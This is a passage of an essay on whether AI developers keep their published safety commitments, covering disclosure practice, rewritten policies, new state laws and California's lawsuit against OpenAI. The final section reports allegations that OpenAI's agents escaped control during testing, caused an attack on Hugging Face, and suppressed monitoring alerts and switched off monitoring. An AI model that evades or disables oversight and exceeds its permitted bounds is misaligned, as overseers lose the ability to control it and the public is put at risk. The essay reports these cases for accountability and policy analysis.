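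Anthropic has also kept promises about reporting, which are easier to keep. It said it would follow its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report with others, and it published a 53-page one on February 11, 2026 (SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026)). Later that month, it published a broader risk report and said to expect the next in three to six months. The next came out on August 14.

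### Missing policies, late reports and unused chips

Broken commitments are clearest when they had a deadline and called for a visible result. Companies that signed up at the Seoul summit had until February 2025 to publish their frontier safety policies. Stelling and colleagues found that six signatories had still not done so at the time of their assessment, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither had a policy in the July 2026 index. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai did, and the reviewers criticised it for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

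xAI had promised in a draft policy to share its test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied to critics that xAI had in fact tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may have been right, in which case xAI had done the tests and broken only the promise to disclose them. It published a card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

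Google also published late. It had promised the White House a report with every significant public release, but it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. The company said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. It later disclosed that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills, so people had been using it for weeks without that information. If experimental releases are exempt, a company can delay a report by calling a release experimental.

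In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. Its superalignment team worked on this problem. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled for computing power. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

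OpenAI's promise is hard to call kept, because it was made to recruit researchers to a team that no longer exists. OpenAI did have until mid-2027, however, and could still have spent the computing power on similar work elsewhere in the company. The wording also left open whether it meant a fifth of those chips each year for four years or a smaller annual share adding up to a fifth. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it has spent on this research since 2023.

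### Eleven months without the bioweapon filters

Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but these included filters that were missing from contractors' conversations until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people giving feedback on Anthropic's models took part in 133 million unfiltered exchanges.

Anthropic traced the failure to a setting meant for internal testing. The setting stopped the filters from blocking dangerous answers and from recording which conversations they would have flagged, so staff had no log that might have alerted them. The company's February 2026 risk report had not examined this group of users.

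After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models scan the conversations it still held. Staff then read 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk and that were not from authorised attack testing. None gave an attacker usable help. This makes serious harm less likely, but it does not show how many dangerous conversations the scan missed. As with the search for security incidents, Anthropic could measure this by planting artificial examples.

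Anthropic broke a commitment only if its promised protections covered contractors. If they did, the breach was accidental and lasted almost a year. But its current policy also requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and it kept that promise by disclosing the gap. A scorecard with a single entry for "kept" or "broken" could not record both the breach and the disclosure.

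### Changing the promise before it applies

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. The company promised to define level 4 before it trained a model that needed level 3 protections, so that it would not be writing the rules for dangerous models while building them. It dropped this promise in a later revision, before it released Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025. It said that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

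The explanation is reasonable, since a model may be dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But the new rule lacks the deadline that made the old one useful. Outsiders also could not be sure that Anthropic had changed the old promise in time, because it depended on when training began, which they could not see.

Other changes came with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' policies:

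- **Google DeepMind** once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The next version just called for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company had also said it would update its safety cases through further attack testing, and later said it might do so if it thought this necessary.
- **xAI** replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Its final policy kept a numerical limit on how often a model may lie but dropped the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattack skills.

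Neither company published a log explaining these changes. Some may have been sensible corrections, and a company can simplify a public document while improving its private practices. But without stated reasons, outsiders can't tell a correction from a weakened commitment. The xAI case looks particularly bad because a model had already exceeded the limit that the company removed.

According to the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so most openly, in its February 2026 policy. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies across the industry. Both can be right, since an honest withdrawal gives a truer picture of one company and shows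 its rivals that they can withdraw with little consequence.

A rewritten promise should therefore count separately from a broken one. The company hasn't deceived anybody who reads the new version, but people who relied on the old one have lost that assurance. When a company can rewrite its promises freely, a promise about next year's models is mainly a forecast of what the company will still want to do then.

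### Promises nobody can judge

Anthropic's policy says that when the company "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it will publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and gave selected partners access. The AI news site gentic.news reported an allegation that Anthropic had broken this rule by not publishing the discussion.

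Anthropic announced the model publicly but let only chosen partners use it, so the allegation depends partly on whether that counts as public deployment. A one-sentence definition in the policy, such as "available to anyone outside the company", would have settled that part of the dispute.

Other promises are even vaguer. Companies told the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse of their products. The researchers who scored this promise had to invent a test, which was whether a company identified such a team and showed that it had enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI and Anthropic failed, but either could say that it had understood "empower" differently.

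All twelve safety policies that SaferAI rated scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. It is very hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to keep risk acceptable, so the absence of known violations is almost no evidence that its models are safe.

### The price of owning up

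Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's lapses comes from Anthropic. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar used Anthropic's account of its security incidents to argue that the company's systems might never have caught them. The criticism was fair, but a company that found the same incidents and didn't disclose them would not have received a letter.

Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the August risk report, which moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, provided that it had not left out the worst mistakes. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described, and he had not expected the company to reveal them all. Comparing companies only by their number of known failures can mislead readers when the companies differ in how hard they look for failures and how much they admit.

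A fairer measure is the share of lapses found by outsiders that the company had already reported. Suppose one developer reports 20 lapses and outsiders independently find five, four of which it had reported. It seems to report about 80% of its lapses, so the true total is probably around 25. A second developer reports none, and outsiders find five. Its share is zero even though it has fewer known lapses (five against 21), and nobody can estimate how many more it has. The method assumes that outsiders are as likely to find an unreported lapse as a reported one, which is doubtful when companies control access.

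The industry's record on this measure is mixed. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On September 16, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure whether an incident mattered.

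Aviation regulators in the United States encourage people to report their own violations. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. AI developers have no equivalent protection, and a candid report of a broken safety commitment may be used as evidence against them in court.

### What changes when a law stands behind the policy

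Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects whistleblowers. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

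The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but a company that ignored obvious warnings would struggle to show that its reassurances were reasonable.

Developers can still change their frameworks, but when they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no justification for the changes SaferAI identified in 2025. The act does much less about vague promises, because a company that says it "may" notify the police complies whether or not it does. The act could even encourage vagueness, since the state can now enforce every precise promise.

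A developer can also separate its legal duties from its broader ambitions. In December 2025 Anthropic published a legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. If the framework promises less, the company can break a voluntary promise without breaching the framework. A misleading public statement about catastrophic risk could still violate the act.

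The gap in bioweapon filters continued for at least the first three months that the act was in force. If Anthropic promised those filters for contractors in its legal framework, the state could argue that the company had not followed it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the whole gap counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The maximum rises to $90 million if each of those 90 days counts separately.

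From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also prohibits false or misleading statements about the safety matters it covers.

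Illinois' Senate Bill 315, which takes effect the same day, has similar rules. Unlike the other two, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

A fine deters a company only if it expects somebody to find the violation, and audits make discovery more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safeguard saves $400,000 and the fine is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000, so the company saves money by cheating. If an audit raises the chance to 60%, the expected fine is $600,000, which is more than the company saves. For a safeguard that costs $10 million, however, the fine would be far too small even if discovery were certain, and deterrence would have to come from the risk to the company's reputation.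 An audit against the company's own framework would also be easy to pass if that framework promised little.

### California against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). So even before Senate Bill 53, developers faced legal risk for their public safety statements, at least if those statements misled consumers.

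Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court can test this assurance much more easily than a general promise to be responsible, because it can examine what the controls were and who was watching. The state also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

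Bonta calls the attack one of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. His office says the company has admitted losing control that often but has not answered detailed questions about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

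Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, especially if the state wins mainly on what OpenAI admitted. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem, so silence would carry a legal risk too, and a win mainly on that charge will encourage disclosure.

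The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up any profits from the practices the state calls unlawful. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has yet tested the allegations.
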